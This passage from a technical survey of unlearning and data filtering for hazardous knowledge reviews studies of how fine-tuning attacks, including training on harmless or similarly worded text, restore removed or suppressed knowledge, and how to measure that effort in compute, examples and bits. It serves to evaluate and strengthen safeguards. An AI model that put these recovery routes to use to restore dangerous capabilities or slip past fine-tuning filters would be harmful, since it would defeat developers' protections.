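It is also unclear how well the method works on a real model. Lee and colleagues tried it with WMDP on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion weights. Relearning became slower, but the score on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used, compared with 20 to 35% in the small experiments. They may be right, but the small experiments were also easier because English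 text contains very little Korean, whereas ordinary and dangerous biology often overlap.

### Relearning from harmless text

If knowledge is absent, training on text that does not contain it should not bring it back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested this in biology and computer security. They used public articles to write general paragraphs related to 15 WMDP questions, and made sure that no paragraph directly answered a test question. They trained unlearned models briefly on these paragraphs, then asked them 70 questions without answer options and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 10. Unlearning by gradient ascent had lowered the average score to 1.27. Training on the harmless paragraphs raised it to 6.2, about the level before unlearning.

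A toy experiment suggests how this can happen. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the pair never appeared. When they retrained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony", it began to produce "Mark" again, although the passages never included that name. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not broken the link between them. The pair came back in every test when the original lists contained it seven times, and in none when they contained it once. Retraining on text unrelated to the pair brought it back much less often, in 20% of tests with lists of women's names and 9% with gibberish.

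In an earlier benchmark called BLUR, text on related subjects had an advantage in restoring unlearned knowledge, but most of it disappeared when *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) corrected two flaws in the comparison. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so the larger ones produced more updates, and BLUR measured recovery only at the end of one pass, although recovery rises and falls during training. The 2026 paper equalised the number of updates and counted the best point. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the meaningless filler text used in page layouts worked about as well as descriptions of Harry.

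Yoon and colleagues think the form of the sentences matters more. They had a model unlearn ten of the invented authors in *TOFU*, then tested whether retraining would make it give their full names again. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another asked for the full names of different authors in almost the same words as the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many single-character changes turn one sentence into another, the first set scored 0.23 for similarity to the test and the second 0.45. After unlearning by 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the similarly worded questions brought the names back within a few updates, but retraining on questions about the same authors brought back none. Nobody can guess an invented name, and only an exact match counted, so the names must still have been in the weights.

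Yoon and colleagues attribute this to which words the unlearning had affected. Nearly all the answers began with some version of "The full name of the author is", and gradient ascent had suppressed this common phrasing more than the names. Once training on other authors restored the phrasing, the model produced the names again. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps of the same training did not bring the names back. Paraphrasing also reduced the harm to the rest of the model. Answers about the authors it was supposed to remember overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing.

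I would not expect form to matter this much outside *TOFU*, whose questions are unusually uniform.

Scientific papers and web pages vary far more. In the WMDP part of BLUR, all the sets of text scored between 0.18 and 0.22 for similarity with the test questions. The finding still matters to companies that sell fine-tuning, because a filter that rejects customers' data on a forbidden subject would let through harmless data in the right form.

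Retraining on harmless text usually restores knowledge more slowly than retraining on the forgotten material. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* when they compared equal amounts of forgotten, retain-domain and unrelated text. They call forgetting irreversible if a model stays well below its old performance after brief retraining on no more data than it had unlearned. The term therefore means only that this much retraining was not enough to restore the model's performance.

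### Scores that rise without usable knowledge

A tester can also overestimate how much knowledge a model has recovered. Hu and colleagues found that a model treated with RMU easily regained its score on multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the same subject.

A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 shows how this can mislead. It tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally scored 73% on the WMDP biology questions. Training on school arithmetic problems raised the RMU version's score from 28% to 70%, while its MMLU score fell by about three points. This looks like the model recovered suppressed biology knowledge. A version unlearned with gradient ascent and retain-domain training rose from 26% to 54%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 25% to 55%. Unlearning had damaged this model so badly that it could hardly answer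 anything, and the arithmetic training had restored its general ability to take a test. The NPO version gained more than 20 points even though it wrote gibberish in response to any question.

The experimenter also read what two of the models wrote after their internal states were altered without retraining. Among the questions whose answers had changed, the written reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. In the rest, it contradicted the chosen answer or didn't support it. But even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer in only 63% and 60% of cases. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning, and the share of false recoveries is smaller than the raw figures suggest. The samples were small.

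The four-choice format matters less for deciding whether knowledge is suppressed or absent. If a model answers questions about independent, held-out facts well above chance, its weights contain information about those facts, even if it cannot explain any of its choices. Deeb and Roger's result is therefore still evidence of suppression, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker would get a useful assistant back. To show that, a tester has to read the model's written answers and check that the model did not simply get better at everything.

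## Relearning measured in compute

Compute is a natural measure of relearning effort because developers already use it to plan training runs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so fine-tuning a model on 1% as many tokens as its pretraining used takes about 1% as much compute. Most researchers simply count tokens instead of calculating compute.

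Research on filtering reports two easily confused quantities based on compute. Effective compute slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on the forget domain. Recovery compute is the compute needed to fine-tune the filtered model until it matches an unfiltered one. The slowdown can be a factor of thousands even when recovery takes little compute.

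### How far behind filtering leaves a model

Rathi and Radford calculate the slowdown from a scaling curve. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They then plotted each model's loss on medical articles against the compute spent on it, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and joined the points with straight lines. A single straight line on such a plot is a power law,

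$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the compute and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A filtered model that used compute $C_f$ has a higher medical loss, $L_f$. Somewhere on the line is the smaller amount of compute, $C_b$, at which an unfiltered model would have had that same loss. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_{\text{base}}(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

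For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The amount of text grew in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew roughly with the square of that number. Dividing the compute by 7,000 therefore means dividing the weights by about 84. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 22 million weights would have, compared with about 330 million after document filtering.

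The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million weights and used only about 900 times less compute than the largest, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending the line past its last point. Reading it as "thousands" is safer.

The exponent $1/\alpha$ also makes the slowdown look dramatic. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so $\alpha$ is small and $1/\alpha$ is large. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a medical loss 19% above the unfiltered model's would give a 30-fold slowdown, and a loss 56% above it a 7,000-fold one. Filtering still did real damage, since the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical examinations. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered with bullying, peer pressure and social media.

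Slowdown is most useful to a developer choosing between filters, because it puts them all on one scale. In smaller models, Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter only after 40% of pretraining made the slowdown about ten times smaller. Randomly flipping even a small share of the classifier's labels also reduced it sharply. The slowdown grew with model size, because the medical loss of filtered models fell more slowly with compute than that of unfiltered ones. This trend may not continue. The researchers warn that much larger models might learn medicine from the few passages the filter misses.

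### What it takes to catch up

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on articles from PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers, until the loss on other PubMed articles matched the unfiltered model's. For each model they used the step size that reached this loss fastest. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU. A model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

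All the filtered models needed more fine-tuning than the unlearned one to relearn the removed knowledge, but by factors far smaller than the slowdowns. Token removal took about nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering did (13 divided by 1.5), while their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 230.

Recovery never takes more compute than one pretraining run, since an attacker with the unfiltered data can train a new model from scratch. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore can't mean that catching up takes 7,000 pretraining runs. The slowdown itself has no such limit. If a filter removed every trace of medicine, an unfiltered model might match the filtered model's medical loss almost as soon as its training began, and the slowdown could be as large as the developer's computing budget allowed.

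In practice, catching up takes far less compute than one pretraining run, because the filtered model has already learned most of what it needs, including grammar, a good deal of biology and how articles tend to develop. The slowdown compares whole pretraining runs, so it includes the compute used to learn these things, which an attacker doesn't have to repeat. An attacker can also train entirely on medical text, whereas the document classifier labelled only 18% of the pretraining documents as medical.

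Filtering left larger models further behind in medicine, but undoing it took a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute. For RMU, an unlearning method, that fraction fell even faster as models grew, so filtering's advantage over unlearning widened.

The RMU results also show that starting loss is a poor predictor of the compute needed for recovery. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss on PubMed articles was about three times that of the model trained with token removal. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the slowdown formula would therefore give the RMU model a slowdown 3.5 billion times larger. Yet its loss fell sharply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, and it caught up first. RMU scrambles the model's internal states on medical text, and a few updates seem to be enough to unscramble them.

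### Ten thousand steps against a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues ran a stronger test, with larger models and a much longer attack. They fine-tuned their filtered models, which have 6.9 billion weights, on the 24,453 papers that had supplied the filter's word list. They went through the papers twice, which took up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs adjusted all the weights, and two used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and uses less compute. The papers were unusually good training material for the attack because they include those from which experts wrote the test questions.

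The researchers tracked accuracy on the WMDP biology questions instead of loss on text. They set no recovery threshold and compared the attacked models with an unfiltered one. The gap was modest even before the attacks. On the multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. When the models did not see the answer options together, the scores were 36% and 24%.

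O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the attack for its full length. They estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards applied after training, which earlier researchers had consistently undone within several hundred steps. In their own experiments, they compared filtering with circuit breaking, both alone and combined with training against simulated attacks on the model's internal states. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when they fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This would be expected if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and filtering leaves it absent.

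The attack ran for 305 million tokens. This doesn't measure how much compute relearning takes, because no run was reported to end in recovery, and O'Brien and colleagues say other attacks would probably do better.

The attack was also small, using 0.06% as many tokens as the 550 billion in pretraining and taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The most thorough version of the filter used about fifteen times as much compute as the attack. The researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data, which has a cost of its own.

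### Knowledge trained into removable weights

Every filter lets through some of the text it should remove, and knowledge localisation is meant to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In their largest model, this part was one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately.

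When text is labelled as part of the forget domain, the training program updates only the reserved weights. When text is labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with no confident label trains the whole model as usual. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Most of the knowledge in unlabelled text from the forget domain also ends up in the reserved weights, because once those weights specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mainly changes them. Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks into the other weights, using a model with 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million tokens, the finished model learned only as much Spanish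 as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, or 0.7% of that number. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The leak also shrank as the models grew, although the largest in this comparison was still tiny.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared localisation with a weak filter, which dropped only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Localisation left the model with a higher loss on biology than either filter did, but used about 5% more compute. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did.

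The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps and 13 million biology tokens for a model unlearned with RMU. With the weak filter, it took 325 steps and 85 million biology tokens. With either the strict filter or localisation, it took 350 steps and 92 million.

Localisation left the model further behind than the strict filter did, but recovery took no more compute. Its advantage is that a developer who cannot label text accurately can get about as much resistance to relearning as a strict filter provides, while losing less knowledge of neighbouring science. One training run also yields two models, and the developer can give trusted users the version with the reserved weights intact.

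### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering normally discards the removed documents, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them to train the model. Its forget domain is medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's work, and its document filter removes the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, *DETER* takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which raises the model's loss on them. The ordinary steps preserve the model's other knowledge. The ascent steps add about 2% to the compute of pretraining.

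They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its loss on other PubMed articles equalled that of an unfiltered model of the same size. For every model they searched for the step size that recovered fastest. The number of tokens needed, in millions, was:

| Weights | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
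| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression increased the compute needed for relearning at every model size, by a factor of about 20 in the largest, and reduced general ability only slightly. It was the only method for which the compute needed rose steeply with model size. This is encouraging, but four sizes of one kind of model are not much to extrapolate from.

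All these attacks used a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. The largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens. Undoing document filtering took 0.0005% of that number, and undoing suppression took 0.010%. The suppression steps used about 200 times as much compute as the attacker needed to undo both suppression and filtering. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the attackers' budgets were small in absolute terms.

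One side experiment confirms that a high starting loss does not predict how much compute recovery takes. Training programs keep running averages of past gradients, and the main experiments kept separate averages for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. When a model with 113 million weights used shared averages instead, suppression looked far more effective, with PubMed loss before fine-tuning 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for separate averages. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and recovery took 1.62 times as much compute as after filtering alone, close to the 1.66 times with separate averages.

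The advantage of suppression also depended on how the researchers measured medical knowledge. They continued fine-tuning the two largest models until the attack reached 0.08% of pretraining, which is 16 million tokens for the model with 1.03 billion weights. Throughout, they measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers on four sets of medical questions. By the end, the suppressed models still gave those answers less probability than models with document filtering alone, but no less than models trained with token removal. Measured by PubMed loss, however, undoing suppression in the largest model had taken nine times as much compute as undoing token removal. The researchers ran this longer attack only once for each model, so the exact point at which suppression lost its advantage over token removal on the medical questions is uncertain.

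### From 0.1 million tokens to 305 million

Document filtering appears in all of these studies, and its apparent cost to an attacker varies enormously:

| Study | Weights | Text for relearning | Test of recovery | Tokens from the forget domain | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | PubMed articles | Unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed articles | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
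| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Unfiltered model's loss on other biology articles | 85 to 92 million | About 5% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Papers on potentially dangerous biology | Accuracy on biology questions, with no fixed threshold | 305 million when the attack stopped | 0.06% |

Model size does not explain the differences. The filtered Wikipedia model, with 254 million weights, needed at least 85 million tokens to recover. One of Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, with 224 million weights, needed 0.12 million, about 700 times fewer. Within their series, undoing document filtering took slightly less training as the models grew. If that trend held, a model with 6.9 billion weights would recover on fewer tokens than theirs did, not thousands of times more.

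The recovery threshold explains much more. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering had raised the loss on PubMed articles by only 0.21, so the attacker had very little loss to recover. A difference of 0.21 means that the filtered model gave each correct token about a fifth less probability, on average, than the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model that set the threshold had learned from educational web pages and had no special training on PubMed. An attacker who fine-tunes on PubMed articles can therefore lower the loss by learning their usual style, without learning much medicine. At 40,960 tokens per update, 0.10 million tokens is two or three updates.

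Glarou and Jaggi checked what their models could do when they crossed the threshold. The model with 521 million weights and document filtering reached the target PubMed loss after 0.12 million tokens of fine-tuning, so it counted as recovered, but it was no better at medical questions than before. Its loss on correct answers had been 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and was now 1.54 above it. It still gave each token of a correct answer less than a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it.

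The RMU version, by contrast, fell from 5.35 to 1.63 on the same questions. Relearning up to the threshold reversed most of the effect that RMU had added to the filter, but left the filter's own effect intact. If the threshold had been based on medical questions, neither model would have counted as recovered at that point.

This shortcut was not available in the Wikipedia experiment. The unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and the test used more articles of the same kind. A filtered model has already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so it can catch up only by learning their biology content. The whole collection contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million to catch up, about two-thirds as many, which looks much more like learning a subject for the first time. The unit of measurement also matters a little, because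 each update used 260,000 biology tokens and the experiment therefore could not have recorded a figure as low as 0.10 million.

Accuracy on questions about specific facts takes even more compute to recover. Text about viruses becomes easier to predict as soon as a model learns the vocabulary, but vocabulary alone is not enough to pick the right answer from four plausible ones. A fact that appears in one or two of 24,453 papers may also need many repetitions before the model reliably chooses it. This probably explains much of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues observed.

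The attack may explain part of it. Their fine-tuning used a step size of 0.00002, while Rathi and Radford's largest models recovered fastest with steps 25 times as large. Larger models usually need smaller steps, so the same step size might not have suited both. But the comparison doesn't rule out a faster attack on the larger model.

Comparisons are safest between methods within one study, where the model size, relearning text and threshold are the same. Even then, the result holds only for that threshold, as the results on medical questions showed for suppression and token removal.

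Two methods can rank the same way across studies even when the size of the gap between them differs. Filtering withstood more relearning than RMU in two sets of experiments, by a factor of 1.5 for document filtering in Rathi and Radford's and about 7 in those of Shilov and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU on top of document filtering instead of testing it as an alternative, so their finding that relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens with RMU as with document filtering alone does not conflict with that ranking.

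Raw token counts from different studies are comparable only if their thresholds are, and expressing them as shares of pretraining does not help. The shares in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. The closest match is between Rathi and Radford and Glarou and Jaggi, who used the same kind of model, forget domain and type of threshold. Even there, token removal took about nine times as much training to undo as document filtering at 1.8 billion weights, but only about twice as much at 1.03 billion. Model size may be the reason, but the studies also differed in how much text they filtered and how they updated the weights. The 305 million tokens do not belong in a ranking of relearning effort until someone sets a threshold for those models and runs an attack that reaches it.

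## Relearning measured in examples and in bits

The number of examples an attacker needs is worth measuring separately from the computing power, because an attacker can rent computing power by the hour but has to find the training text. Documents on a hazardous subject may be few or held privately by a company or a government, and a novice who finds some may not be able to tell which are correct.

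Scarce data is a less durable barrier than scarce compute. Every attacker has to pay for compute, but once one person has assembled a good collection of data, others can copy it for almost nothing. Finding the right documents may also get easier. A classifier good enough to keep a subject out of pretraining data could also find documents on that subject in unsorted text, which is a reason for developers to be careful about publishing one.

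### Counting examples up to a threshold

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give a definition that carries over to relearning. Let $D_n$ be a set of $n$ examples drawn at random from the forget domain, and let $A(\theta, D_n)$ be the model that learner $A$ produces from the starting weights $\theta$ and those examples. The sample complexity is the smallest $n$ that brings the expected loss down to the recovery threshold:

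$$n^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(A(\theta, D_n))] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The hitting time counted updates. This counts distinct examples, and the learner may train on them for as long as it likes.

A more common test fixes the number of examples and compares the resulting scores, which can put the candidates in the wrong order. Whitney and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input: the raw pixels, the internal states of a network trained on other pictures, and a compressed code. With 60 examples, the compressed code gave the lowest loss, but none of the three was near the threshold of 0.1. Classifiers using the pretrained network's states reached that threshold with 3,395 examples and those using raw pixels with 31,936, while those using the compressed code had not reached it when the data ran out. A tester who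 fine-tuned two treated models on 60 documents each and called the one with the higher loss safer could make the same mistake.

If the data run out before the model relearns the knowledge, the tester can report only that the sample complexity is greater than $n$, and only for the learner used. Sample complexity is also an average over random draws, so it may overstate how many examples an attacker would need with an expert's help in choosing them.

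It is also unclear whether to count examples or compute, because an attacker can train on the same examples more than once. O'Brien and colleagues made a second pass through their papers, which doubled the compute but not the number of examples. Repeated passes let an attacker make up for some missing data with compute, at least until the model starts to memorise its examples and does worse on new questions. Repeated passes can matter a great deal for learning facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate that a model with a trillion weights would need 100 passes to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

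Synthetic data makes the count even harder. Suppose an attacker has 100 documents and uses another model to rewrite each one in 100 ways. The fine-tuning run then uses 10,000 documents, but the attacker had to find only 100. If the other model knows the subject, it may also have added facts that none of the originals contained, in which case even 100 understates the information used in training. A useful report would give the number of original documents, the number of passes and the model that did the rewriting.

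### Sending the answers one at a time

A count also treats all examples alike, although some may change the model's predictions much more than others. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures in bits what the model learns from the examples. It builds on an older technique called prequential coding, which *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) explains using two people, Alice and Bob.

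Alice has a list of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They hold identical copies of a model and of the training program, including the random seed. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an answer the model gives probability $p$. This is the model's loss on that answer, converted to bits. Both then train their copies on the answer, so the copies stay identical, and Alice encodes the next one with the updated model. The messages get shorter as the model improves. Their total length is the sum of the losses during the first pass through the data, each measured just before the model trains on that answer.

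Some of this total never turns into better predictions. If an answer could be worded in two equally good ways, Alice has to spend a bit on the wording every time, however much the model has learned. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the finished model would still need for each new answer, which is its loss on a separate test set. The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

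$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,\ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ before the model trains on that pair, and $\theta^*$ stands for the final weights.

Suppose the losses on four examples are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the final test loss is 0.5. The four losses exceed the final test loss by 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, for a total of 2 nats, since the losses use natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to about 2.9 bits. The table compares this learner with four others.

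| Learner | Losses before each update | Final test loss | EDL in nats | EDL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Slow | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Quick, then more passes | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Learns nothing | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled at the start | 20, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 28.1 |

The slow learner starts and ends at the same loss as the quick one but has a higher EDL, because Alice had to send more information about the answers before the model could predict them. Alice sends nothing more when the model makes further passes over the same four examples, since Bob already has the answers. If those passes improve the final model, the EDL rises, because the model has learned more from the same data.

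The learner that never improves scores zero, so a low EDL indicates easy relearning only if the model reached the recovery threshold. Surplus description length, an earlier measure by Whitney and colleagues, avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed threshold $\epsilon$ instead of the final test loss. It adds up the surplus over an unlimited supply of examples for as long as the loss stays above $\epsilon$. With a threshold of 0.5, the quick and slow learners would still score 2.0 and 3.0 nats if their losses stayed at 0.5, but the learner that never improves would score infinity. This measure seems to suit relearning better, because the tester sets the recovery threshold in advance. Donoway and colleagues prefer EDL because a tester can compute it from any finite dataset.

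The last learner in the table behaves like a model treated with RMU. It relearns faster than the others but has by far the highest EDL. Surplus description length has the same flaw. After unlearning, a model's individual losses are more informative than their sum.

### What the score depends on

The slow learner might be slow because the subject is new to the model, or only because the tester made each update too small. Donoway and colleagues prove that changing the training algorithm can change the EDL, using the example of gradient descent with a tenth of the step size. They consider this desirable because some procedures do learn more from the same data. But when EDL is used to measure protection, this dependence on the algorithm gives it the same weakness as a hitting time for a single learner.

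Even the batch size matters, because Alice codes a whole batch before either copy learns from it. If the quick learner took its four examples in one batch, each would take about 2.0 nats to code, and the EDL would be about 6 instead of 2. Perez and colleagues reduce the dependence on any one algorithm by training several kinds of model and letting Alice use whichever gives the shortest code for the next block of answers. With $M$ kinds, she sends an extra $\log_2 M$ bits per block to tell Bob which one she used.

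The order of the examples affects the result of any single run. If the order is random, the effect averages out over repeated runs. Perez and colleagues report the mean of five runs.

The choice of test questions has a larger effect. Suppose 1% of the questions cover the dangerous part of a subject, and learning that part saves three bits on each of them. The average saving across the whole test is then 0.03 bits per question, which a tester could easily miss. The test should therefore concentrate on what the developer meant to remove.

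### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. Relearning knowledge that was suppressed rather than removed is a form of elicitation, but elicitation also covers abilities that nobody tried to remove. For example, a model asked what 2 + 2 is might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already give all three answers, and a single example can show it which kind the user wants.

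If a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, an example that fits only one of them carries three bits. The example's answer can be a simple yes if the other seven rules predicted no. Such answers have to be rare, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average. Donoway and colleagues are wrong to write that an answer with little information can still share $\log m$ bits with a choice among $m$ rules, because shared information is an average and can't exceed the information in the answer.

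Their simplest picture of teaching has $K$ separate concepts. Each training example shows one of them at random, and knowing a concept saves $\Delta$ bits on every later question about it. After $n$ examples,

$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\,\big[\,1 - (1 + n/K)\,e^{-n/K}\,\big]$$

With few examples, the final model is hardly better than it was during training, so the training losses are only slightly higher than the final loss. The gap widens as the model covers more concepts, and the EDL per example rises until $n$ is about $1.8K$. After that, most examples repeat concepts already covered, and the EDL per example falls. In elicitation it should fall from the start. A tester can therefore use the shape of the curve as well as the total EDL. Learning the expected answer format can cause a misleading dip early on, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the words that contain the answer.

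Experiments support the distinction. The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. Donoway and colleagues report both curve shapes in Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights and in Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. When they shuffled the answers, the EDL fell to nearly zero, which indicates that EDL does not just measure effort.

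In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual sign, and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. Learning the first skill cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and turned the teaching curve into an elicitation curve. This is a problem for narrow filters, because the neighbouring skills they deliberately leave in place may also reduce the information needed to learn the skill they remove. However, the experiment used ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, and the size of the effect for a filtered subject is unknown.

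*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many weights fine-tuning may change, rather than measuring the information in the examples. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest program that brings a model to a target score. The program may contain compressed training examples, a prompt or a few new weights. On school mathematics problems, the pretrained models they tested scored at most 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of one with 32 billion weights to 72.2%. Other improvements needed far longer programs. The smallest model's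 score on the same problems kept rising until the program reached about six gigabytes.

These lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which may take a large set of training data. Only the first attacker would have to do that work if the finished program were shared. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the idea to open-weight models. If the shortest program for a dangerous task is about as long with the model as without it, releasing the weights has not made the task easier. They have no good way to estimate the length without a model. A developer could instead compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but the difference between their two upper limits could be larger or smaller than the true difference.

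### A floor under arbitrary facts

A better learner could lower all the figures so far, but for some knowledge there seems to be a minimum that no learner can get below. Li gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and choosing among them takes about nine bits. The year can't be deduced from other facts, so if the model doesn't hold those nine bits, they have to come from outside.

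To state this generally, let $Y$ be the set of removed facts and let $\theta$ stand for everything the learner starts with, including the model's weights and any texts it has to hand. A learner that ends up knowing all of $Y$ must have received at least

$$H(Y \mid \theta)$$

bits, where $H$ is the entropy of the facts given that starting point, or the average number of bits needed to specify them to someone who already has it. For 1,000 unrelated founding years, this is about 9,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues' model of teaching agrees, since its EDL levels off at $K\Delta$, which is also 9,000 bits for 1,000 facts worth nine bits each. The number of examples can be higher than the number of facts. If the examples come at random, it takes about 7,500 of them, on average, to see all 1,000 facts at least once.

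The test has to cover the facts taught in training. If a model learned 1,000 random birthdays but was tested on other people's birthdays, its EDL would be about zero, even though it had stored thousands of bits.

The argument is sound within its limits, and it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, the amount of compute or the attacker's skill. Progress in AI does not seem to weaken it either. Li tested 100 open-weight models with known release dates and found that newer models recalled no more rare facts than older models of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, Li reports that the model size needed for a given score has been halving about every three and a half months.

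But the floor is very low, since nine thousand bits is little more than a kilobyte, or less than a page of plain text. The complete answer key to the 3,668 four-choice questions in WMDP is 7,336 bits, and a learner that already has the questions would need at most that much to restore a perfect score. Reaching a recovery threshold of 70% would take about a third of that, even if every answer were arbitrary. An answer key would not restore the knowledge behind the answers.

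The floor also doesn't measure how hard the bits are to get. A person can look up nine bits in an encyclopedia in a moment, but might have no way to get them if they exist only in a laboratory's private records. That lack of access would protect the information much more than its size would.

### Knowledge that can be worked out

Much of what a developer wants to remove, such as mechanisms, methods and explanations, follows at least partly from the science that stays in the model, and whatever follows from $\theta$ adds nothing to $H(Y \mid \theta)$. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without using any human games. By the standard definitions, its strategy contains almost no information beyond the rules and the short training program, so the floor is close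 to zero even though AlphaZero clearly learned something.

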